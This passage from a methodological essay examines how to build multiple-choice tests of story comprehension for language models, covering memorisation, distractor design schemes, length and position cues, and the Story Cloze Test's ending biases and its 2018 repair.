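Short stories behind a paywall are another possibility. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) rates the risk that models have memorised stories from *The New Yorker* as very low, because the magazine protects its copyright and charges for access. It rates stories from writing workshops as low risk and stories from Reddit as medium. These ratings are based on where the stories appeared, but many of the *New Yorker* stories won awards or were anthologised, and people discuss such stories online. A closed-book check would be better evidence.

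Unpublished stories are safer. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, 2024) obtained them from their writers, who also judged models' summaries of their stories. A writer needed 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90. For a test of motives, writers could also help decide the correct answers, as long as they rely on the text and not on what they had in mind. Such stories are scarce because each writer has few good, finished ones that are still unpublished, and not every writer wants to take part in research on language models. Subbiah also asked that the data sent to the models not be used for training, because otherwise running the test could add the stories to later models' training data.

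Commissioning simple stories is easier, as Richardson and colleagues did for MCTest, but the characters' motives can't be very complicated if a seven-year-old has to follow the story.

A program can also produce new stories in any quantity. In *RECON* (2026), Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi generate criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Their program first generates a plan of the events, the evidence and the conclusions that depend on it, then derives the questions and answers from that plan. A language model then turns the plan into prose. The designer therefore has something like a causal network before the text exists. To check the answer key, Moharir and colleagues gave students the relevant evidence for 200 questions. The students' majority answer matched the key for 86.5% of them, and a review of the rest found no errors in the key.

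These case files are closer to investigators' reports than to stories about people's motives. A designer could instead have a model invent the whole story, but the plot may have holes. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that model-generated stories had more than twice as many plot holes as human originals. In a test about causes, a plot hole can leave a question without a correct answer.

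### New stories that a model can predict

Even when a story is new, a model can answer questions about it from a script (the usual sequence of events in such a situation) if the story is as predictable as the man opening his umbrella.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Moharir and colleagues gave three models all 1,604 RECON questions without the case files, and set aside 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. The files had just been invented, so the models could not have remembered them, but some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. If three models guessed blindly at questions with four options, at least two would be right about 16% of the time. But RECON's questions come in several formats, some of them harder to guess, and the models could decline to answer, so we can't tell how much of the 11.8% was luck and how much was prediction. Repeating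 a no-story test on unfamiliar stories enough times to average out the luck would give a better estimate.

Stories written by models may be especially predictable. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures a story's tension by forecasting how it continues, and compares fiction from *The New Yorker* and from amateur writers with stories by highly ranked models. The models' stories lacked tension, although they scored well under the usual grading schemes.

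The story about Mara, who gave away the concert ticket from her brother Jonas and then told him she had lost it, is harder to predict, because it departs from the script. Here is one of the earlier questions with options added:

> Why did Mara miss the concert?
>
> A) She had lost her ticket
> B) She had given her ticket away
> C) She was ill
> D) She had quarrelled with her brother

The correct answer is B. Someone who has not read the story would probably choose A or C, since people often miss concerts for those reasons. A program that matches words would also tend to choose A, because it shares words with what Mara tells Jonas.

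If Mara instead left the ticket on a bus and told Jonas the same thing, she would be telling the truth and A would be correct. The story would be just as new, but a model could answer correctly from the script alone. The original version requires the text because Mara is lying, which the script does not predict.

Even in its short form, the question "Why did Mara say she had lost the ticket?" hints that she lied, because people seldom ask why someone said something true. If one of the options is "So that Jonas would not find out she had given it away", a reader who has not seen the story could work out most of the plot. The question about missing the concert gives no such hint.

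If every story in a test departed from what usually happens, the test would leave out ordinary events, and a model could do well by always rejecting the ordinary explanation. It is better to include some stories in which the ordinary explanation is correct, even though a model may answer questions about them correctly without reading the story.

### Short passages and long novels

A writer can plan a departure most precisely in a short passage. In a four-sentence story, the writer controls every fact and can draw the whole causal network, and a second person can check the answer key in a minute. But a few sentences can hold only a few causes, and readers have to supply much of the rest from general knowledge. In a novel, an action may depend on events many chapters apart. Yu and colleagues found that 88% of PRELUDE's items needed evidence from more than one part of the book. But nobody is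 likely to draw a novel's full causal network, and few people will read a novel just to check an answer key.

Questions about long texts test a model's ability to handle length as well as its comprehension. In DetectiveQA, a small Llama 3.1 model scored 39% without the novels and 28% with them. Xu and colleagues found that it could pick out almost no clues once a text exceeded 100,000 tokens, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could follow a plot. Later models cope better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on SagaScale held steady even when the test included books of up to a million tokens. But when a model does fail on a novel, the tester still has to find out whether length was the cause.

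Testing the same story at several lengths can help show whether a model has trouble with length. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Fiction.liveBench does this with 36 questions about 30 stories, each of which comes in several shortened versions that keep the key details. If a model answers correctly from the shortest version but not from the full story, it probably had trouble with the length. It may also have had trouble telling which events mattered, which is part of following a story but is no longer necessary once the less important events have been cut.

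For questions about causes and motives, unpublished stories of one or two thousand words are a reasonable compromise. They are long enough to develop a motive and include a few events that turn out not to matter, but someone checking the answer key can still read the story twice in under half an hour.

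## Writing wrong answers that only a reader of the story can reject

The wrong options affect how much of the story a reader needs, so even a good question about a good story can make a bad test item. If the wrong options are silly, a model can find the correct answer by elimination. If one of them is also right, a careful reader may choose it and be marked wrong. Under the expert rubric in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026), wrong options should seem plausible to people who have not understood the text and clearly wrong to people who have.

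A writer can meet both conditions by basing each distractor on a specific misunderstanding of the story. The writer works out what a reader with that misunderstanding would believe and offers that belief as an option. The wrong answers a model picks then help show why it fails. Two models may both score 70%, but one may mostly pick misreadings when it is wrong, while the other mostly picks things the story never mentions.

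### Three schemes from reading tests

In *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020), the four answers to every question have fixed roles. The correct answer depends on the *critical span*, the part of the text with the information needed to answer the question, and normally avoids that span's wording. The second answer is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span. The third draws on another part of the text, the *distractor span*, and may be a true fact that doesn't answer the question. The fourth sounds plausible but has no support in the text. The answers are ordered by the comprehension they reflect, from full to none. Someone who picks the second answer found the right part of the text but misunderstood it. Someone who picks the fourth may not have read the text at all.

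One of their items uses a news article about Bolivia, which won an exemption from a 1961 drugs convention so that its indigenous people could chew coca leaves. The question asks what the convention was for. The correct answer is that it regulates international drugs policy. The second answer, that it was for discussing whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca, describes the later dispute about the treaty instead of its purpose. The third mentions Bolivia's constitution, which comes up in the article for another reason. The fourth is about extraditing drug traffickers, which would be a sensible aim for such a treaty but is never mentioned in the article.

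People who answered such questions after reading chose the second answer more often than the other wrong ones and the fourth least often, as the scheme predicts. But Berzak and colleagues used news articles and avoided questions that call for speculation or much outside knowledge. Working out a character's motive usually takes some of both.

*Technical Manual 2018* (Davison, Biancarosa and colleagues, 2018) describes MOCCA, an American test for children of about eight to eleven. Each item is a seven-sentence story about a character with a goal. The sixth sentence is missing, and the child picks one of three sentences to fill the gap. The correct answer is a *causal inference*, which supplies what the reader needs to get from the fifth sentence to the seventh. Of the two wrong answers, a *paraphrase* only restates the character's goal, and an *elaboration* adds something from outside the story.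 According to the US Institute of Education Sciences' summary of the college version, *Multiple-choice Online Causal Comprehension Assessment for Postsecondary Students (MOCCA-College)*, an elaboration draws on background knowledge, may be tangential and doesn't make a causally coherent connection.

The two types of wrong answer come from studies in which readers described their thoughts aloud. Children who read words well but understood poorly tended to rely on either paraphrase or elaboration.

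We can make an example by removing the third sentence from the story about Mara, who gave away her brother's present and lied about it. Jonas gives Mara his only concert ticket, the neighbour cannot get in to hear her daughter sing, and, after the gap, Mara tells Jonas that she lost the ticket. The correct answer, "Mara slipped the ticket under the neighbour's door", explains the ending. The wrong answers are a paraphrase, "The neighbour had no way of getting in", and an elaboration, "Mara thought how lovely the singing would be". Both fit the gap grammatically and concern the right people. The paraphrase also misleads programs that match words, since it repeats more of the story than the correct answer does.

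But fixed roles also create a pattern. A model that had seen enough MOCCA items might learn to pick the sentence that settles whether the character reaches the goal, without following the story. A designer who publishes practice items, or who shows a model several solved examples before testing it, should vary the roles.

MOCCA originally had a fourth option, an "uninformative" wrong answer. Davison and colleagues dropped it because choosing it revealed nothing about how a child had gone wrong. They also cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Rodriguez, which concluded that more than 80 years of research supported three options over four. Blind guessing scores 33% on average with three options and 25% with four, but adding a fourth option that nobody would choose doesn't lower guessing scores much in practice. If a writer can think of only two mistakes that a reader might really make, two wrong answers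 are enough.

ROAR-Inference, a reading assessment from Stanford, also uses three options, one for each of three levels of coherence. The correct answer fits all the relevant evidence. A partly coherent answer uses a detail from the passage but doesn't connect it properly to the question. A minimally coherent answer may seem plausible from the question or from general knowledge, but has no basis in the text. These two distractors roughly match the third and fourth answers in STARC. ROAR-Inference has no separate option for a misreading of the critical passage, which is often the most revealing mistake about a motive.

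### A key that many readers already know

ROAR's dolphin item shows how a scheme can give every option a role and still leave the key guessable. The passage states that dolphins like being around other dolphins and animals. Tory, a photographer, swims in the sea with some other people. Her pictures turn out well even if a single dolphin appears, and she is delighted by the way the animals interact with the swimmers. The question is why she can get great photos of dolphins.

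The correct answer is that dolphins are social animals. The partly coherent distractor is that dolphins enjoy being around other dolphins, which a careful reader can reject because Tory gets good photos of a lone dolphin. The minimally coherent distractor is that Tory enjoys being around dolphins.

Many people could choose the key without the passage, because it is well known that dolphins are social, and this is a reasonable explanation of why they come close to a camera. The wording of the options also helps, since both distractors contain a form of "enjoy being around" and the key doesn't. The partly coherent distractor also implies the key, because dolphins that enjoy the company of other dolphins are social animals. Someone who noticed this could reason that the distractor can't be the only correct answer, and choose the key.

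This may matter little in a classroom, where the aim is to see how a child combines a text with what they know. ROAR classes the item as script-implicit, meaning that it needs background knowledge. But a correct answer to it is very weak evidence that a model read the passage.

A small change to the story would turn the well-known fact that dolphins are social animals into a distractor. In the changed story, a single dolphin would ignore several silent photographers and swim up to Tory, who was humming, and the question would ask why her photos were better than the others'. That fact couldn't explain the difference, because it would apply equally to everyone in the water. The correct answer would be that the dolphin came towards the humming, but a reader who relied on general knowledge would have a good reason to choose the distractor.

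ROAR's beetle item has the opposite weakness. The question offers green, brown and orange as the colors the beetles might turn when they see one another, and general knowledge is little help in choosing. But the passage gives the answer in almost the same words as the question, so a program could find it by matching words.

### Distractors made from causes and effects

For questions about causes, a writer can also take distractors from the causal network by choosing events that are in the story but have the wrong place in the chain.

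Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 4,145 short passages. The questions ask what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, or what would have happened if the past had been different. Each question has five options, and there are four kinds of distractor. A *contradictory statement* conflicts with the passage or the question. An *unfounded statement* adds something that doesn't follow from the passage. A *causal reversal* swaps cause and effect. An *irrelevant fact* is true in the passage but has no causal link to the question.

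A reversal for the question "Why did Mara slip the ticket under the neighbour's door?" would be "Because she had told Jonas it was lost". Both events are in the story and one helped cause the other, so a model cannot reject this answer from their connection alone, but it can if it also tracks which came first.

Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers chosen by Gemini 3 Flash, which got about 91% of the cause questions right. Of its errors on those questions, 46% were irrelevant facts, 29% unfounded statements, 14% reversals and 12% contradictions. If every question had one distractor of each kind and all were equally tempting, each kind would account for about 25%. Irrelevant facts therefore seem to be the most tempting distractors on cause questions, at least for this model. On the questions about a different past, about half of its errors were unfounded statements.

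Some of those irrelevant facts may be partly relevant. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, brake failure causes a car crash, and the distractor is that the car was driving on Main Street. Being on Main Street doesn't explain the crash, but if the crash happened there, it was a necessary condition. Choosing this distractor is therefore a different mistake from choosing the colour of the car.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, in which programs read news reports and picked the most direct cause of an event. Its 2,831 questions use three kinds of wrong answer: events that happened later, events that share names or keywords with the target event but didn't cause it, and background factors. If the event is a flood, prolonged heavy rain counts as a direct cause and global warming as a background factor.

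In the sample question, the event is that videos of an assassination circulated on social media. The correct answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. The wrong answers are that the gunman's weapon was handmade, that security arrested him, and that Abe took a government post in the early 2000s. All three relate to Abe or the shooting, but a person who had seen none of the reports would probably still choose correctly, because the event description mentions an assassination and only one option describes anyone shooting.

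Background factors are the hardest of these distractors to defend as wrong. Three annotators labelled pairs of events as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one, and their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cao and colleagues let a question have several correct answers, because a real event may have more than one direct cause. About 44% of the questions in the training and development sets have more than one correct answer. They also chose background distractors partly because language models had given them low scores as causes, so the line between cause and background partly depends on those scores. In a test that allows only one correct answer, a background condition works as a wrong answer only if readers clearly prefer another option as the explanation.

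The schemes overlap more than their names suggest:

| What the reader got wrong | Distractor that represents it |
|---|---|
| Misread the passage that matters | STARC's second answer; many of METER's contradictory statements |
| Chose something from the text that doesn't answer the question | STARC's third answer; MOCCA's paraphrase; ROAR's partly coherent answer; METER's irrelevant fact |
| Answered from general knowledge | STARC's fourth answer; MOCCA's elaboration; ROAR's minimally coherent answer; many of METER's unfounded statements |
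| Confused cause with effect | METER's causal reversal; SemEval's later event |
| Took a condition for an explanation | SemEval's background factor |

### Four options for Mara's lie

Here is a first attempt at STARC options for the question about Mara's lie, with the key first:

> Why did Mara say she had lost the ticket?
>
> A) So that Jonas would not find out she had given it away
> B) So that Jonas would not find out she had sold it
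> C) Because the neighbour's daughter was singing
> D) The ticket had gone missing

B is meant to attract a reader who knows that the ticket changed hands but has misunderstood how. C is a true detail from another part of the story. D is what someone who hasn't read the story would probably guess, because people who say they have lost something usually have.

The set has several flaws. A test-taker who has never seen the story can narrow the choice to A and B, because they share their first nine words, which suggests that the writer made one by altering the other. The correct answer is the longest option, at 12 words, while D has five. The grammar also varies: A and B state purposes, C begins with "because", and D is a bare statement. The question hints at a lie, and the words "would not find out" in A and B confirm it.

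This version repairs most of that:

| Option | Role | Why a reader of the story can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| She had given it away | Correct answer | |
| Jonas wanted the ticket back | Misreading of the critical span | He asked about the concert, not for the ticket |
| The neighbour's daughter was singing | True detail from elsewhere | It explains the gift, not the lie |
| The ticket had gone missing | Plausible without the story | Mara had put it under the neighbour's door |

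Each option is now a five-word statement, and no two share a distinctive phrase. A guesser who suspects a lie still has to choose between two options, because Mara might also have lied to avoid giving the ticket back. The options would appear in random order in the test.

The drawback of this repair is that the new key gives what Mara was hiding but leaves out her wish to hide it, which the reader must now infer. A designer who wants the motive stated could use "She was hiding that she gave it away", but would then have to lengthen the other options and make at least one of them mention hiding something too.

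The option about the daughter is still imperfect because the singing, like Jonas's gift, is a remote cause of the lie. The instructions should therefore call for the *best* explanation. The option may also look odd to someone without the story, because the question doesn't mention a neighbour.

A reader may choose the wrong answer "The ticket had gone missing" because they ignored the story or because they read it and believed Mara. Both mistakes get the same score, but an easy extra question, such as who gave Mara the ticket, can show which one the reader made. A reader who believed Mara will know that it was Jonas.

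### Length, grammar and position

Teachers and examiners have long had rules for writing options. The rules require, among other things, one right answer, plausible distractors, and options that fit the question grammatically. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez reviewed them in 2002, drawing on textbooks and research studies, and Tarrant and colleagues used a list of 19 common flaws in 2006. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied that list to 12 benchmarks for language models.

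Balepur and colleagues found that models tended to score lower on items that broke several of these rules, and that removing flawed items changed the models' rankings more than chance would. So flaws in how an item is written can hide what a model understands as well as give answers away.

Length is the easiest cue to overlook, because writers tend to lengthen the correct answer with qualifications until nobody can dispute it. Models may also favor long options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images treat length as a sign of correctness, and that length often outweighs the image when the options differ only subtly. Such a model scores higher when the correct answer is long and lower when it is short, for reasons unrelated to comprehension. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize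 across Option Length* (2025) describes a simple check, which is to lengthen the right option in one version and a wrong option in another, without adding useful information, and see whether the model's answers change.

Options should also be equally specific. If the key names a person, a place and a reason while the distractors are vague, a model can pick the key by its detail. An *odd one out* is a related problem. Balepur and colleagues give the example of Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer from the options that the question is probably about recycling, which is closer to answering the question.

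Berzak and colleagues prefer the four answers to be worded either all similarly or all distinctly. When a question has to have three similar answers and one that stands out, each role should stand out equally often across the test. They also discourage an answer that is simply the opposite of another, since the pair suggests that one of them is right. In their own set, the average answer length for the four roles ranges from 6.9 to 8.1 words, and the key averages 7.2.

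The correct answer should appear equally often in each position. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) examined 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges, where the correct answer is in position A 28.9% of the time and in position D 21.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, given the options without the question, answered A on 92% of the items tested. It scored 29%, above the 25% expected from guessing, only because it favored A. Balancing the positions removes this advantage, and shuffling each item's options several times shows whether a model favors a position.

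Options can match in form and still give away the answer, as the same examination shows. Always choosing the longest option would score only 27.8%, and no rule based on length or position scored much above 30%. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% with the questions hidden. Ovcharov attributes the difference to implausible wrong options, which may name the wrong authority or describe something that isn't in any law. A story item can have the same fault if its distractors describe things people rarely do. After matching the length and grammar, the writer should read the four options alone and ask which one sounds most like real life.

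Language models can help find these flaws, but their reports need checking. Balepur and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with human ones. On benchmark items, GPT-5 was right about 81% of the time, while declaring every item free of flaws would have been right 74% of the time. On examination questions for students, where flaws were rare, GPT-5 was right 87% of the time, while declaring every item free of flaws would have been right 93% of the time. GPT-5 still found some flaws, so its reports can serve as a list of items to look at. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) adds that finding a broken rule, improving the item and improving the measurement are separate achievements. Shortening a key can make it tidier, for example, but only new answers from readers and models can show whether the test has improved.

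### Distractors that are also correct

The more tempting a writer tries to make a distractor, the more likely it is to be true. In *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025), which covers fill-in-the-blank questions, 8.6% of the distractors that a model wrote to be hard were invalid, compared with 1.6% of the original distractors and 0.2% of those written to be easy. If a test used three of the hard distractors per item, and the errors were independent, about 24% of its items would have at least one invalid option.

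This error is especially likely in questions about motives. "She did not want to hurt Jonas" would be a more tempting distractor for the question of why Mara lied, but many of the people who chose it would be right.

One safeguard is to write beside each distractor the sentence from the story that makes it wrong. "The ticket had gone missing" is wrong because Mara slips it under the door. No sentence rules out a wish to spare her brother's feelings, so that option has to be removed. This test is stricter than STARC's rule that the fourth answer should have no support in the text. In a question about a treaty's purpose, lack of support is usually enough to make an option wrong. But stories leave many true motives unstated, so a motive distractor needs something in the story that counts against it. If a distractor is a true detail, such as the daughter's singing, the note should instead explain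 why it doesn't answer the question.

Testing the questions on readers catches some problems the writer misses. Berzak and colleagues tried each question on 32 people and marked it for revision if fewer than half chose the correct answer after reading, or if more than 30% chose any one distractor. They also marked questions that more than 60% of people answered correctly before reading. A popular distractor may be an effective wrong answer or a second correct one. The percentages alone can't distinguish the two, so the writer has to ask the people who chose it why they did.

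### Distractors written by language models

Writing three good distractors for every question is slow, so many designers now use a language model to write them. Some also specify the role each distractor should play. For *AmharicStoryQA*, Azime, Angamo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write questions about Ethiopian folktales, each with a correct answer and three distractors: one biased by world knowledge, one unrelated statement and one factually false option. Three people then rated the questions, but their rating guide describes a slightly different set of roles: plausible, opposite and irrelevant.

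On the English version, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 98.6% without special training. The stories may be easy, or the model may have seen them before, since they come from a public website. But the roles probably contributed too. An unrelated statement is easy to reject, and so is a false one if it conflicts with common sense, which leaves only one plausible wrong answer. The same model scored 38% on the Amharic version when its instructions were also in Amharic, so these items can still reveal that a model doesn't understand the language, but they can barely distinguish between models that read English well.

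Assigning each distractor a role works better when people edit the results. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write METER's distractors, then had annotators revise any that were ambiguous or didn't fit their category. Another group of annotators discarded items that still fell short. Three people reviewed each item at both stages.

*From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written and human-written items for Portuguese schoolchildren, using 12 stories. Experts gave the human-written distractors an average plausibility rating of 3.93 out of 5 and those of Gemma 2, the lowest-rated model, 3.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts also checked whether the options included the answer found in the story. It was missing from five of the 40 human-written items that reached this check and from four of GPT-4o's 38. People, GPT-4o and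 Gemma 2 each wrote 45 items, and 33 from each group passed all the experts' checks. When one model wrote the question and another wrote the options, only 25 of 45 passed, which suggests that an item's question and options are better written together.

Leite and colleagues then gave the items that had passed to 284 children, about 45 per item. Each of the three distractors attracted at least one child in 19 of the 33 human-written items, 17 of Gemma 2's 33 and 15 of GPT-4o's 33. With so few items, these differences are also weak evidence. But the counts show that many distractors attracted no children, whether a person or a model wrote them, even though experts had found them fairly plausible. Such trials are uncommon. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) notes a general lack of student data to validate the automatic methods now used to evaluate distractors.

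Other studies found flaws in options that models wrote without such checks. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports items for data science courses in which the key was much longer than the distractors, or in which every distractor contained a negation and the key did not. Balepur and colleagues examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU that uses model-written distractors to lower scores. Scores did fall, but some of the new distractors were implausible and others were also correct, so part of the added difficulty came from bad items.

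Rewriting can also make distractors too tempting. When Ovcharov rewrote the distractors in the judges' examination, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low means the options still carry information about the key, which a model could use if it learned to avoid whichever option sounded best. A writer who asks a model for more tempting distractors should therefore aim for an options-only score close to chance, and revise the options again if the score falls far below it.

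## When the options alone reveal the answer: the Story Cloze Test and later repairs

The Story Cloze Test is the best-documented case of a story test whose options revealed the answers. Researchers published it in 2016, others found in 2017 that a program could answer much of it correctly without the stories, and a new version followed in 2018. The reader gets the first four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings, so blind guessing scores 50%. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that Karen became good friends with her roommate, and the wrong one is that Karen hated her. The test doesn't explicitly ask why anything happens, but a reader has to infer what the earlier events would lead to.

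### How paid writers produced the endings

For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues collected about 49,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They removed the fifth sentence from 13,500 of these and paid other workers about 10 cents per story to write a right ending and a wrong one. Both endings had to include a character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone. If the writers had always followed the second rule, nobody could have rejected an ending as absurd without reading the story.

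Mostafazadeh and colleagues then joined each ending to its four sentences and had three more workers rate whether the result made sense. They kept an item only if all three gave the right ending the top rating and the wrong ending the middle one. This left 3,742 items, about 28% of those written, which they split equally between a test set and a validation set for developing programs.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues reported a human score of 100% because the filter had removed every item on which the raters disagreed. The score therefore doesn't show that a new group of readers would make no mistakes.

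The best program they tried scored only 58.5%, and one that chose the ending sharing more words with the story scored 49.4%. Another program ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more hits in a search engine. It looked for only one of the cues in the endings, but its score of 52.0% seemed to confirm that the endings gave little away. The researchers concluded that a model that did well would be showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

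### Answering from style

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the endings in the validation set, without the stories. Its features were the number of words, sequences of one to five words, and strings of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, so these sequences captured sentence structure more than content.

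When the classifier labeled endings one at a time, it got 64.5% right. Exactly one of the two endings in each test question is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the label with lower confidence. With this step, it scored 72.4%.

These are the main differences they found:

| | Right endings | Wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 8.75 words | 8.47 words |
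| People | More pronouns | More often start with a name |
| Last word | More often a past-tense verb | More often a common noun |
| Verb forms | More infinitives, such as "to ask" | More "-ing" forms |
| Description | More adjectives and more use of "and" | Fewer of both |
| Tone | More exclamation marks | More negative words, such as "hates" |

Each difference is small, and a reader might go through a hundred items without noticing any. The classifier did well by combining many weak cues.

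The same person wrote both endings for a story, so the differences can't come from differences in style between writers. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing a right ending and writing a wrong one put people in different states of mind. They note that wrong endings resemble deceptive writing, which also tends to have fewer pronouns and more negative words, but they say this explanation needs more research.

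Part of the explanation may simply be that someone who has to write a wrong ending quickly can deny whatever the story was leading up to. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017), a report on a contest based on the test, includes three sample items, and two of their wrong endings do this. In one, Gina has searched everywhere for her phone, and the wrong ending is that she didn't want it any more. In the other, Sammy has tried to crush coffee beans with a hammer, and the wrong ending is that he wasn't that much into coffee. Another quick method is to replace an object with something unrelated. The word "pizza" appeared unusually often in wrong endings, perhaps because it was the first thing that came to the writers' minds.

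Schwartz and colleagues also compared the new right and wrong endings with the original fifth sentences, which the stories' own writers had written. The classifier distinguished original endings from new right endings 68.5% of the time and from wrong endings 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for right endings from wrong ones. Using an author's own sentence as the key and hiring someone else to write the distractors may therefore make the key easier to spot.

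### Programs and a person without the plot

In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) reached almost the same result with a neural network. It scored 74.7% with the whole story and 72.5% with only the endings, so the four sentences of plot added about two points.

They also tried simple rules. Choosing the more positive ending scored 58.7%, and choosing the longer one 53.2%. Choosing the ending with fewer words like "not" and "never" scored 55.4% overall, but this rule could distinguish the two endings in only about a fifth of the pairs. If coin flips settled the others, the rule was right about 76% of the time when it applied.

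Cai and colleagues gave one annotator 100 pairs of endings without their stories, and he chose the right ending for 78. With one person and 100 pairs, this is a rough estimate, compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 85%. The annotator also already knew the test, so he may have had some idea of what wrong endings looked like.

He used general knowledge as well as style. "The glasses fixed his headaches immediately" is much likelier than "the optometrist gave him comfortable sneakers", whatever came before. A story could make the sneakers the right answer, but Cai and colleagues found that such stories seemed to be rare. The rule that endings had to be sensible on their own evidently hadn't worked very well. A writer who knows the story and needs an ending that doesn't fit it will often write one that wouldn't fit most stories.

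The contest organisers wrote that the classifier that scored 72.4% might have learned either an accident of how this test was made or something general about how stories end. Perhaps people really do end stories on a happy note and refer to the characters by pronouns, but a program that relies on those patterns isn't using the events of the particular story. In the contest, Schwartz's team combined the style features with a language model that took the stories as input. On its own, that model scored 67.7%, less than the classifier scored without the stories. Together they scored 75.2%, the best result among the eight teams.

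### Version 1.5

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) set out to replace the test's items. They first built their own classifier that used only the endings, and it scored 71.5% on the original test, now called version 1.0. They then collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting endings.

The first way kept the old task and added instructions. Writers still produced a right and a wrong ending, but both had to stay on the story's subject, differ by no more than two words in length and, where possible, have a similar tone. The second way used the story's own fifth sentence as the right ending. Another worker made the wrong ending by editing that sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense on its own and stay within three words of the original's length, and workers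 couldn't just insert "not". Because an edited sentence keeps much of the original's structure, it leaves less room for the writer's own style.

In a trial, the endings-only classifier scored 70.9% on items made the first way and 69.5% on items made the second, a slight improvement. Sharma and colleagues then had three workers check each story with each ending, as before, and kept the items on which all three agreed. The result, version 1.5, has 1,571 validation items and 1,571 test items.

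Two other systems help show what changed. The first, then the strongest on the original test, combined the sequence of events, the emotional course of the story and its topic. The second is an early GPT model, whose scores appear in the slides for the team's conference talk, *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018). Cui, Che and colleagues later tested a stronger endings-only model on both versions in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019).

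| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 100% | 100% |
| Early GPT, with the story | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| Strongest earlier system, with the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier, endings only | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Cui and colleagues' model, endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |

The strongest earlier system lost almost 17 points and scored below a classifier that saw no stories. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the biases in the endings, even though its features looked like story comprehension. GPT lost only about five points, so a better model could still answer most of the new items when it had the story.

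The repair was only partial. Sharma and colleagues call 64.4% high for a program that ignores the story, and they acknowledge that other patterns must remain in the new endings. Their slides give a lower figure for the same classifier on version 1.5, 55.8%, which would make the repair look nearly complete. The published paper's figure is safer to use, and Cui and colleagues' stronger model still found cues in version 1.5, scoring 69.1% without the stories. The problem was worse on version 1.0, where a model could score 80.6% from the endings alone, compared with 90.1% for Cui and colleagues' best system with the stories included.

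### The original items are still in use

Some researchers switched to the new version. *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (2019) used version 1.0 for development and treated version 1.5 as the real test. But *XStoryCloze*, released in 2022 by Meta's AI research group, FAIR, is a professional translation of version 1.0 items into ten languages, including Russian, Hindi, Swahili and Basque. Its release notes identify the source as the validation split of the "Spring 2016 version", the contest report's name for the original 1,871 validation and 1,871 test items. Cai and colleagues' annotator got his 100 pairs from the same validation split.

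Translation probably removes some of the cues, such as four-letter strings peculiar to English. Others should remain, since a negative or odd ending is still negative or odd in Hindi.

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues used XStoryCloze to study how language models represent stories. They found internal features that were more active the more story-like a text was, and switched them off. On the English items, Gemma-2-2B normally scored 82.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 85.0%. Switching off these features lowered Gemma's accuracy by about 9 points more than switching off the same number of random features, and Llama's by about 6 points more. They take this as partial evidence that the models use such features for commonsense inference, because they consider the test to require tracking characters and how events develop.

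The drop has a second possible explanation. If a person can pick the correct ending 78% of the time without the story, part of a model's 82.7% may also come from the endings alone, and the features that Liu and colleagues switched off may have helped it judge which ending sounded more natural. Unlike the 2017 classifiers, these models weren't trained on labelled Story Cloze endings for the experiment, so their endings-only scores could be well below 72%. Repeating the experiment without the first four sentences of each story would show how much of the drop remains.

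Anyone who wants version 1.5 has to check the number of items. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "story_cloze"* lists a "2018" set with 1,571 validation items, which matches version 1.5, and an older set with 1,871. The University of Rochester's official page, *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora*, describes its latest release as having 3,744 items, the same number as the original.

### Making keys and distractors the same way

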